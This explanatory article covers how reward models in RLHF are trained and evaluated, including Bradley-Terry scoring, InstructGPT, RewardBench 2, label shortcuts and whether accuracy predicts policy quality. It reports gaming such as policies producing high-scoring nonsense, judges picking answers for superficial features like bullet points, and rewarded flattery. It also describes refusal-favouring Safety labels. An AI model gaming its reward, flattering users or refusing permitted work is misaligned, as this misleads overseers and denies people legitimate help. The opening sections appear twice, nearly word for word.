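# How to measure and report what learned reward models prefer

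## What a reward model is and why its preferences need measuring

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the answer's score. Developers train it on records of people choosing between answers, so that it scores the chosen answers higher than the rejected ones. They then use the scores to train a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Saying that a reward model "prefers" one answer to another means only that it gives that answer the higher score, not that it has wishes or feelings.

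RLHF uses human choices because many requests have no answer that a program could check. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot, and asks which is better. Unlike "Who is the president of the United States?", that question has no right answer, and nobody knows how to write a formula that would score the poems. But most readers can say which one they like more, and RLHF starts from those judgments.

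Users interact with the language model trained using a reward model's scores, not with the reward model itself, and most testing has also focused on the language model. If the reward model has learned an unintended preference, the first sign may be odd behaviour in a finished product, with little evidence of the cause.

### From human choices to a trained model

The standard recipe comes from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It turned GPT-3, which only continued the text it was given, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and collected prompts, mostly from customers of its API. The contractors first wrote good answers for a training set of roughly 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, which gave a starting model that could at least answer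 a question.

Next, the contractors ranked the models' answers to about 33,000 prompts, with four to nine answers per prompt. Each ranking breaks up into preference pairs, each with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one, so four answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36. To build the reward model, the researchers took a language model (the reward model's "base model"), removed the last layer, which normally produces the next word, and had the network output a single number instead. Then they trained it to predict the contractors' choices.

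In the last step, the starting model becomes the "policy", the usual term for the model in training. It receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The 31,000 prompts for this stage had no human labels. A penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model. Without this penalty, language models often end up writing high-scoring nonsense, as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out.

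### What a score means

To get from choices to numbers, developers nearly always assume the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that a person chooses answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between the scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, the logistic function, turns any gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which comes to the same thing as minimising this loss over all preference pairs:

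loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the network scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen answer one point below. Most of the correction therefore comes from pairs the network gets wrong.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt and subtracting 3 from the score of every answer to another therefore doesn't change the loss. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that such shifts also don't change the choice probabilities or the policy that training aims at. Ouyang and colleagues used this freedom to shift their reward model's scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged 0.

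Anyone measuring a reward model's preferences can compare scores only between responses to the same prompt. If a cake recipe scores 4 and a letter of condolence scores −1, we can't conclude that the model prefers the recipe, because the two answer different prompts and the training data never compared them. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that a reward model is a proxy learned from comparisons and that its raw score should not be treated as an absolute measure of worth.

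Even within a prompt, the gap measures how reliably people choose one answer, not how much better it is. In an example from Casper and colleagues, actions of type A are always worth 1 to an evaluator. Actions of type B are worth 10, but the evaluator notices this only 40% of the time and otherwise rates them 0. B's average rating is 4, but A wins 60% of head-to-head choices, so a model fitted to those choices scores A higher.

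The assumption also rules out some patterns of choice. If people tend to pick A over B, B over C and C over A, no three numbers can reproduce that pattern. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the model must predict that A beats C 88% of the time, whether or not people choose that way.

### What training does with the score

The policy that RLHF aims at has a simple form. Write π_ref(y|x) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and β for the weight of the penalty for leaving that model. The policy with the best balance of score and penalty is then

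π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y) / β)

At the optimum, each answer's probability is the starting model's probability for it, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the score and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows in which direction and how strongly the reward model shifts the probabilities.

If two answers' scores differ by 1, people would choose the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of that answer against the other by e^(1/0.5), or about 7.4. If the starting model produced the two equally often, the trained policy produces the higher-scoring one 88% of the time, counting only those two. With β = 1, it would do so 73% of the time, the same as the human choice rate. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds by about 22,000, and the policy almost never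 produces the other answer.

So a light penalty turns a moderate human preference into nearly a rule. I think this is the best reason to care about small gaps in a reward model's scores.

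## What a reward model is and why its preferences need measuring

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers train it on records of human choices, so that answers people chose score higher than answers they rejected. They then use the scores to train a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model "prefers" one answer to another only in the sense that it gives that answer a higher score.

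RLHF starts from human choices because many requests have no answer that a program could check. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot, and asks which is better. Unlike "Who is the president of the United States?", a request for a poem has no right answer, and nobody knows how to write a formula that would score the results. But most readers can say which poem they like more.

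Users interact with the language model trained using the reward model's scores, not with the reward model itself, and most testing has also focused on the language model. If the reward model has picked up an unintended preference, the first sign may be odd behaviour in a finished product, with little evidence of its cause.

### From human choices to a trained model

The standard method comes from OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company turned GPT-3, which only continued the text it received, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and collected prompts, most of them from customers of its programming interface. The contractors first wrote good answers for a training set of about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, which produced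 a starting model that could answer questions.

Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking can be split into preference pairs, which consist of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one, so four answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36. To build the reward model, the researchers took a language model (the "base model" of the reward model), removed the last layer, which normally produces the next word, and had the network output a single number instead. Then they trained it to predict the contractors' choices.

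In the last step, the starting model becomes the "policy", the usual term for the model being trained. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The 31,000 prompts for this stage carried no human labels. A penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model. Without this penalty, language models often end up writing nonsense, as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out.

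### What a score means

To get from choices to numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that a person chooses answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between the scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, the logistic function, turns any gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which comes to the same thing as minimising this loss over all preference pairs:

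loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the network scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer one point below, the loss is 1.31. Most of the correction therefore comes from pairs the network gets wrong.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt and subtracting 3 from the score of every answer to another therefore leaves the loss unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that such shifts change neither the choice probabilities nor the policy that training aims at. Ouyang and colleagues used this freedom to shift their reward model's scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged 0.

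Measuring a reward model's preferences requires comparing its scores for responses to the same prompt. Suppose a cake recipe scores 4 and a letter of condolence scores −1. This doesn't show that the model prefers the recipe, because the two answer different prompts and the training data never compared them. The difference in score between two letters of condolence written for the same prompt is meaningful. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that a reward model is a proxy learned from comparisons and that its raw score should not be treated as an absolute measure of worth.

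Even within a prompt, the gap measures how reliably people choose one answer, not how much better it is. In an example from Casper and colleagues, actions of type A are always worth 1 to an evaluator. The evaluator rates actions of type B 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks their worth in the other 60% and rates them 0. B's average rating is 4, but A still wins 60% of head-to-head choices, so a model fitted to those choices scores A higher.

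The assumption also rules out some patterns of choice. If people tend to pick A over B, B over C and C over A, no three numbers can reproduce that pattern. If A beats B and B beats C, each 73% of the time, the formula implies that A beats C 88% of the time, whether or not people actually choose that way.

### What training does with the score

The policy that RLHF aims at has a simple form. Write π_ref(y|x) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and β for the weight of the penalty for leaving that model. The policy with the best balance of score and penalty is then

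π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y) / β)

The formula multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, then rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to one. A real training run only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows the direction and strength of the reward model's influence.

If two answers' scores differ by 1, people would choose the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of that answer against the other by e^(1/0.5), or about 7.4. If the starting model produced the two equally often, the trained policy produces the preferred one 88% of the time, counting only those two. With β = 1, it would do so 73% of the time, matching the human choice rate. With β = 0.1, the odds increase by a factor of about 22,000, and the other answer almost never appears. A light penalty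 can therefore turn a moderate human preference into a nearly certain choice, so small gaps in a reward model's scores are worth finding.

### Implicit rewards and LLM judges

The policy formula also runs backwards. Given a starting model and a trained one, it yields the reward for which the trained model would be optimal:

r(x,y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

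The last term doesn't affect any choice, so we can drop it. The remainder, called the implicit reward, is high for answers that training made more likely and low for answers that it made less likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method built by Rafailov and colleagues, puts the implicit reward into the loss given above and trains the policy directly on preference pairs. The policy still encodes the preferences, but there is no separate reward network for an outsider to query. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) expected this to make it harder to see how values are encoded, but granted that fewer training steps might leave less room for things to go wrong.

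A third source of reward is the LLM judge, an ordinary language model instructed to say which of two answers is better. Lambert reproduces a well-known judging prompt from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, which tells the model to be impartial, ignore the order and length of the answers, and finish with a verdict of A, B or tie. Judges can also work from a rubric, a written list of grading criteria. In one set-up in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small open model, Qwen3-8B, answers yes or no for each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of these verdicts.

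In 2026, RLHF is one of several methods developers use after a model's initial training on text. Lambert's textbook, titled *The RLHF Book* online, places it beside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics, which can do without a model of human preferences. The scalar network remains the textbook way to model preferences, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the Bradley–Terry objective the most common one for reward models. Some developers now use generative reward models, which write their judgements out as text, much as an LLM judge does. According to the data company Kili Technology, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek replaced scalar reward models in its DeepSeek-V4 with a generative one for tasks that are hard to verify, using rubric-guided data. According to Lambert, generative models still tend to score lower than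 scalar ones on tests of reward models.

### Preference, value judgement, bias and harm

Writing on reward models often slides between four claims that need different evidence.

| Term | Meaning | Evidence it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | One answer scores higher than another answer to the same prompt | Two scores |
| Value judgement | A pattern of preferences on a moral or political matter | Scores that point the same way over many prompts and wordings |
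| Bias | A consistent preference for a feature that a stated reference does not share | The scores, plus the reference: people, a rule or a judge |
| Harm | Damage to someone through the trained model | The trained model's behaviour and what it does to people |

Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe together, and a reward model scores a confident wrong answer above a hesitant correct one. That is a preference, though nobody would call it a value judgement. Whether a consistent pattern of such scores amounts to a bias depends on the reference they are compared with. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that labellers may themselves reward confidence in a wrong answer, and they may also mistake length for helpfulness. A reward model that faithfully reproduces those labellers' judgements is unbiased relative to them but dangerously biased relative to the pharmacology. A report of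 bias is therefore close to meaningless unless it states the reference.

Value judgements are also difficult to measure. If a reward model scores an answer favouring stricter immigration rules above one opposing them, the answers probably also differ in tone, length and quality of argument, so we can't tell from one pair which difference affected the score. Even if the pattern persists across many rewordings, it is a bias only relative to some group's opinions, and another group may share it. Papers on RLHF also use "value" in two senses without always specifying which. In reinforcement learning, as Lambert observes, a value is a numerical estimate of future reward, while in discussions of ethics it is a moral principle.

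A reward model outputs a number, which harms nobody by itself. Harm occurs only if the policy learns the reward model's preference and acts on it in an interaction that leaves someone worse off. Ouyang and colleagues at first had their contractors mark answers as potentially harmful, but stopped because this required too much guesswork about how people would use the text. For example, the same toxic text can hurt someone if it comes from a customer chatbot, but could also help train a better filter for toxic language.

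A reward model can also cause harm even when it has no bias relative to its labellers' preferences. Reward models learn what people approve of, and Casper and colleagues stress that this can differ from what benefits them. For example, people may approve of flattery that doesn't benefit them.

### The diagnosis of 2023

Much of the case for studying reward models in their own right goes back to Lambert and colleagues. They wrote in 2023 that developers and outsiders heavily scrutinized finished language models but left the reward model unexamined, and that it was "deemed good when it is good for the downstream task". Lambert had written more bluntly in an earlier essay on Interconnects that there was no guarantee that reward models "even remotely match our actual preferences".

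Judging a reward model by the policy trained with it is unreliable, even though the policy is what people use. Casper and colleagues point out that the result also depends on the training algorithm, the computing budget and many smaller settings, so a bad policy does not prove that the reward model is bad. Worse, the final test usually relies on human approval, the same signal used in training, so a mistake that fooled the labellers will probably fool the testers too. The training and test criteria can also differ. InstructGPT's contractors put helpfulness first when they compared answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished model. Good results in that final evaluation are therefore weak evidence of what the reward model learned from the comparisons.

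Lambert and colleagues trace the neglect to the field's history. In control theory, an engineer chooses a quantity to minimise, such as the energy a machine uses, and a best solution exists. Reinforcement learning used rewards, such as the score in a game, that were still fixed and well defined. RLHF kept the methods for maximising reward but replaced the fixed reward with a model of human preferences. Its other line of descent runs from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which told people to weigh a good by its probability, through Jeremy Bentham's calculus of pleasures, to a theorem John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. They showed that a person whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of a single number. Designers of reward models can appeal to this theorem, but it applies to one person with settled preferences, whereas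 there are many labellers and their preferences drift, sometimes within a day's labelling. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* adds that preferences depend on how a question is framed.

This history produced habits of practice that nobody had defended, which the paper calls presumptions. It lists six, three of which are directly relevant to measurement.

The first of these three is that pairwise choices can stand for human values. A choice between two texts records neither how strongly someone felt nor why. To account for strength, Meta trained Llama 2's reward model to give a wider score gap where labellers had expressed a stronger preference, but Lambert reports that the team dropped this in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. The economist Amartya Sen long ago raised another objection, that what a person chooses and what the person thinks better are separate matters. The mathematics does not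 require the strong claim, however. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats Bradley–Terry as a local approximation that does not take human values to be literally scalar. On that reading, one can test how good the approximation is on a given subject.

Another assumption is that one model can combine many people's preferences. Suppose 60% of labellers firmly prefer answer A and 40% firmly prefer B. The fitted score gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. It would be the same if every labeller were undecided and picked A 60% of the time, so the score doesn't distinguish disagreement between labellers from indecision within each one. With this gap, β = 0.1 and even starting odds, the policy formula gives answer A a probability of about 98%. Casper and colleagues describe this outcome as the majority winning, with disagreement treated as noise.

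*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how standard reward learning can act as a hidden social welfare function, meaning a rule for combining many people's wishes into one ranking. It can violate natural axioms for such rules and give labellers a reason to misreport their preferences. DPO has the same problem, because making the reward implicit does not determine whose preferences count.

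A reward model starts as a language model already trained on a vast amount of text, so the presumption that its preferences come only from the collected data may be wrong. Lambert and colleagues asked for tests that deliberately vary this base model.

Their paper argues from history and theory and reports no experiments, so it gives reason to suspect a problem but doesn't show how large it is. The best evidence on the other side at the time came from Ouyang and colleagues, who split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of people whose data they were trained on and 69.6% of the choices of people in the held-out group. This small drop suggests that merging preferences can work tolerably among similar labellers. But all five groups came from one team, chosen by one screening test and working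 from one set of instructions, and more than 96% of the prompts were in English. The company itself said that the procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly its labellers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of "human values".

Those percentages come from the only direct test of reward models in common use at the time, in which researchers hold back some of the human choices and count how many the model predicts. The contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so a reward model at 72.4% appears to predict a contractor's choices about as well as another contractor would. But a single accuracy figure averages over all the people and subjects, so, as Lambert and colleagues warned, it is unlikely to reveal conflicts between the people whose choices make up the data.

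## Benchmarks of agreement with human choices

The standard test of a reward model is still the one that Ouyang and colleagues used, predicting held-out human choices. Accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher:

accuracy = (pairs with r_chosen > r_rejected) / (all pairs)

Guessing at random which of two answers a person preferred is right 50% of the time. InstructGPT's reward model was right about 70% of the time, and newer models do no better on ordinary people's choices. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced PPE, a benchmark that includes votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 judges on those votes, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and each agreed with between 60% and 70% of them. People often disagree about which answer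 is better, which limits how many of their choices any model can predict.

Accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between the two rewards. A pair ranked correctly by a margin of 0.01 counts as much as one ranked correctly by 5. By the policy formula with β = 0.5, a gap of 0.01 raises the policy's odds of producing the higher-scoring response over the other by 2%, and a gap of 5 multiplies them by about 22,000.

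### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Because human choices are noisy, *RewardBench* (2024), the first public benchmark for reward models, uses pairs in which one answer is demonstrably better. Its first author, Lambert, had complained a year earlier that nobody examined reward models directly. The benchmark has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, in four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Many pairs came from existing chatbot tests, and the builders checked the labels by hand. Other pairs compare working code with buggy code, or test whether a reward model favours refusing when it should refuse and answering when it should answer. Part of the aim was to learn which values reward models embed.

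*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the first version, and the team saw signs that outside developers had tuned their models to that version. About 70% of the new prompts are unpublished questions that real users typed into a chatbot. The team checked the prompts for overlap with 20 common tests of language models, because a reward model might score well on material it had already seen. The answers come from 20 language models and some human writers.

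Outside the Ties subset, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones. The reward model passes only if it scores the right answer above all three, so guessing yields 25%.

| Subset | Prompts | What makes an answer right | How the builders decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no false claims | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program checked the rule |
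| Math | 183 | The result is correct | Majority vote among model answers, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | It declines a request that it should not fulfil | GPT-4o applied written criteria, then people checked |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question asked | Wrong answers came from slightly altered prompts |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several equally good answers | The team wrote the answers with AI help |

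The overall score is a plain average of the six subset scores, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt.

Ties is the only subset that takes account of the size of the gaps between rewards. One prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5, "violet" 2 and the wrong answer "brown" 1. The model earns credit because both right answers get higher rewards than the wrong one. But it loses credit on the second part of the score because the gap between the right answers is 3, while the gap between "violet" and "brown" is only 1. With β = 0.5, training on these rewards would multiply the odds of "red" against "violet" by about 400, even though both are correct.

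Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a small open reward model, came first in the results Malik and colleagues published, with 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on Focus and 96.7% on Safety but only 66.3% on precise instructions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as an LLM judge, scored 79.5%.

Later scores are higher, but they come from easier versions of the test. Lai and colleagues report 93.4% for GPT-5, after splitting each four-way question into three pairs and dropping Ties. A judge that gets 93.4% of these pairs right could get anywhere from 80% to 93% of the four-way questions right. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes a third version, which shows judges all four answers at once, leaves out Ties, and sets aside 500 of the remaining 1,763 cases for developing the judging instructions. Two "RewardBench 2 scores" may therefore not be comparable. Both sets of scores also predate the current language models,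 so today's best judges may well score higher.

### Equal accuracy, different preferences

Suppose a test has 100 pairs of answers. In 80 of them, one answer is correct and the other is wrong. In the other 20, a user asks whether to turn down a job abroad to look after an ageing parent. Depending on the details of each case, labellers chose the answer that favours the user's career in 10 pairs and the answer that favours the family in 10. Reward models A and B both get the factual pairs right, but A always prefers the career answer and B always prefers the family answer.

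| | Factual pairs right (of 80) | "Career" pairs right (of 10) | "Family" pairs right (of 10) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 10 | 0 | 90% |
| Model B | 80 | 0 | 10 | 90% |

The two models have the same accuracy but disagree on every question about the parent. Training would push one policy towards telling people to leave and the other towards telling them to stay. In general, two models that each have accuracy *a* (of at least 50%) can disagree on up to 2(1 − *a*) of the pairs, which is 20% when both are at 90% and 60% when both are at 70%.

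Malik and colleagues trained two reward models on the same preference data, and both average 68.2% on RewardBench 2. The one built on Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open chat model, scores 89.8% on Safety, while the one built on Qwen 2.5 7B scores 83.1%, a difference of about 30 prompts. On Math, the Qwen-based model leads by 68.3% to 57.9%. These scores don't prove that the models reward different values, since the one with the lower Safety score may simply be worse at recognising a refusal. But a developer who compares only the averages won't see that choosing between the models means trading Safety performance against Math performance.

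### Whose choices the labels record

Averaging over people hides as much variation as averaging over subjects. An accuracy of 72% could mean that a reward model agrees with every labeller 72% of the time, or that it agrees with two thirds of them 90% of the time and with the rest only 36% of the time, which is worse than chance.

Most benchmarks publish a single label per pair, so readers can't tell these cases apart. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of counselling conversations, is an exception because it also reports how often individual practitioners agreed with its labels. The chosen answer in each pair is what the counsellor in the source case said, and the rejected one is a language model's reply with a subtle fault, such as judging the client. Three licensed practitioners reviewed 200 of the pairs and picked the chosen answer in 86%, 92% and 94% of them. Their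 majority vote matched the label in 96%, which Zhou and colleagues take as proof of high reliability.

All three practitioners agreed in 84% of the pairs. The only breakdown consistent with these percentages is 160 pairs in which all three backed the label, 32 in which one dissented, and 8 in which all three rejected the answer that the benchmark counts as correct. A reward model that scored 100% would therefore contradict all three practitioners in those 8 pairs. The 32 dissents may be slips or may reflect a real difference in how people practise therapy, but a majority label does not record them.

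*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines the better answer by what each user wants, rather than assuming one answer is right for everybody. It uses 2,830 questions on the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and with a list of points that user wanted covered. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a "chosen" answer that covers the points and a "rejected" answer that avoids them. Human raters gave the chosen answers about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's wishes and the rejected ones about 1.5. General quality differed less, with helpfulness on society questions averaging 4.97 for chosen answers and 4.30 for rejected ones.

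The best judge, again Gemini 3 Flash, peaked at 75.94%. In the main test, the reward models had no information about the user. They could beat chance only where the user's wishes overlapped with what people generally like, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, or where the chosen answer was better overall. Adding the user's raw history to the input lowered accuracy. The result shows that reward models built for an average user don't adapt to individuals on their own, but 76% doesn't measure how well they could adapt if developers trained them to.

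### Shortcuts in the labels

A reward model can also get a pair right for a reason unrelated to the subject being tested. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for surface features that predict the label. GPT-4o proposed candidate features, each written as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for whether the answer has more than 300 words. The researchers kept the features that predicted the label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.

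They measured strength with the odds ratio. For example, a value of 6 means that the odds of rejection are six times as high for answers with the feature as for answers without it.

| Subset | Feature | Predicts | Odds ratio | Share of answers with the feature that carry this label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 | 82% |
| Focus | More than 3 bullet points | Rejected | 6.1 | 81% |
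| Safety | "Sorry" or "apologies" | Chosen | 25.5 | 89% |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 | 86% |
| Factuality | Section headings | Chosen | 2.8 | 47% |

Ties also showed sensitivity to length. In precise instruction following, none of the 95 candidate features survived, perhaps because all four answers to each prompt there come from the same language model.

In most subsets, three quarters of the answers are rejected, so labeling every answer "rejected" is right 75% of the time. The 82% for long Focus answers is a modest gain over that. Apologies in Safety matter far more, since only a quarter of all answers are chosen, but 89% of those with an apology are. This happens because Malik and colleagues combined one answer that declines the request with three that comply. A reward model that simply scored refusals higher would therefore do very well on Safety.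 The first RewardBench included requests that a model should not refuse, which would have exposed this bias.

Ravuru and Srivastava analysed the labels but tested no reward model on them, so their work does not show whether reward models use these cues. A cue in the labels may not affect a model, since in their experiments on whether one sentence contradicts another, a word pattern with an odds ratio of 10 had no reliable effect on either of the two classifiers they tested. Malik and colleagues, however, found one hint of shortcut use in Factuality. Reward models were better at spotting errors that a language model had inserted on instruction than errors that arose naturally, so the inserted errors may carry some recognisable trace.

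### Does accuracy predict a better policy?

Developers mostly care about accuracy because they hope that a more accurate reward model will train a better policy. According to Malik and colleagues, Wen and colleagues asked in 2024 whether the two are related. In the same year, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reported that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after training. PPE, with 18,593 prompts and 113,836 answers, was meant to predict those results better. But Lai and colleagues point out that its policies were trained with DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers, whereas in ordinary RLHF the policy keeps producing new ones.

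Later tests used either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. In best-of-n, a fixed language model writes n answers and the one the reward model scores highest is selected. In reinforcement learning, the language model is trained to raise its scores from the reward model, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

| Test | Reward models compared | Procedure | Correlation of accuracy with results |
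|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best of 16 | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | 0.72 (calculated from their table) |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Reinforcement learning | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best of 16 | 0.26 (ranks) |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO | 0.37 (ranks) |

The 0.87 is the most solid number here, and it makes sense because picking the best of 16 answers is nearly the same task as picking the best of four. But it depends on a fairly weak language model writing the answers. Malik and colleagues found that when stronger models wrote them, too many of the 16 were correct for the choice to matter much.

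Their PPO result is much less reliable than the 0.72 figure suggests. Nine of the 17 reward models came from the same family as the policy and had trained on similar prompts. These nine scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7 across nine tests, up from 54.1 before training. Another five differed from the policy in base model or training prompts. They scored between 65.8 and 72.6 on the benchmark but produced worse policies, which averaged between 54.5 and 58.5. The reward model with the highest benchmark score of all 17 improved the policy by only 0.4 points.

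The team deliberately made the last three reward models bad by training them on swapped labels. The worst scored 6.1 and lowered its policy's score to 38.0. Without these three, the correlation changes from 0.72 to −0.72. So accuracy can identify a very bad reward model, but among the decent ones it did not help predict which would train the best policy. Because Malik and colleagues reported results from the best point in each training run, their figures may miss policies that later got worse through over-optimisation.

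Lai and colleagues studied generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored almost the same on a pairwise version of RewardBench 2 (87.9% and 88.5%). The team then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B with each. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but real performance kept improving under Qwen3-14B and collapsed under RRM-32B.

Their explanation is that RRM-32B often chose the right answer for the wrong reason. In their example, a user says a presentation went terribly. The kind answer is better than the clinical one, but the judge chooses it for its bullet points. A policy trained by such a judge would learn to write bullet points. To detect this problem, they had Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's reasons with reference reasons. On RewardBench 2, 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct choices failed this check, compared with 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's.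 Training a judge on labels alone can make the problem worse. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, such training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of correct choices that were badly justified from 40.0% to 46.9%.

The share of pairs where a judge made the right choice and gave an acceptable reason correlated with the trained policies' performance at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy alone. But the comparison covers only seven judges, and one of them, RRM-32B, accounts for much of the difference. Recalculating from the published scores without RRM-32B gives 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy, so checking reasons still looks better, but by much less. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons, so the check partly measures agreement with Gemini. The check also can't be applied to scalar reward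 models, which give no reasons.

Ma and colleagues compared six scalar reward models using a tiny policy of half a billion parameters, whose answers a larger language model graded against each user's wishes. Their benchmark predicted the resulting ranking better than two rival sets of personal preferences, whose rank correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. They call the benchmark a faithful predictor, which overstates the evidence. With six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Swapping two neighbours in the benchmark's ranking can change its correlation by up to 0.29, which is more than its lead over the closest rival (0.17 for best-of-n and 0.23 for PPO). Such a swap is quite possible because the models' accuracies have error margins of about three points either way, and several models are closer together than that. An alternative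 measure that gives more weight to the top ranks yields 0.48 for PPO, but it uses the same six models.

Like Casper and colleagues, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) warn in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the reward is only one of several influences on a trained policy. Separating these influences would take many more training runs than anyone has reported. Each of Malik and colleagues' 17 runs took two days on 16 graphics processors.

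### What accuracy can reveal about values

A pair can count towards accuracy only if somebody decides which answer is right. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues left subjective matters out of the Safety subset and preferred questions with a correct answer, to avoid favouring certain groups' preferences. That is sensible for a test of competence, but it removes most of the questions on which people's values differ. A model could therefore score 100% while favouring answers that express any particular view on immigration or religion.

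Some value judgements remain in the labels. In one Safety prompt, a user asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun, and the benchmark counts refusal as correct because of the risk of infection. Someone who thinks adults may take such risks would label the helpful answer as correct instead. A high Safety score is therefore some evidence that a reward model shares the benchmark builders' view of when to refuse, but a model that simply rewards apologies would also score high.

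Low accuracy is easier to interpret. A reward model that picks the labelled answer in only 20% of clear two-way pairs on some subject systematically prefers what the labellers rejected. For scores in the middle, the direction of the errors is more informative than their number. In the example above, all ten of model A's errors favour the career over the family, and a table of errors by direction would have shown this. Developers could publish such tables, broken down by subject and labeller, from data they already have.

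## Paired answers that differ in one feature

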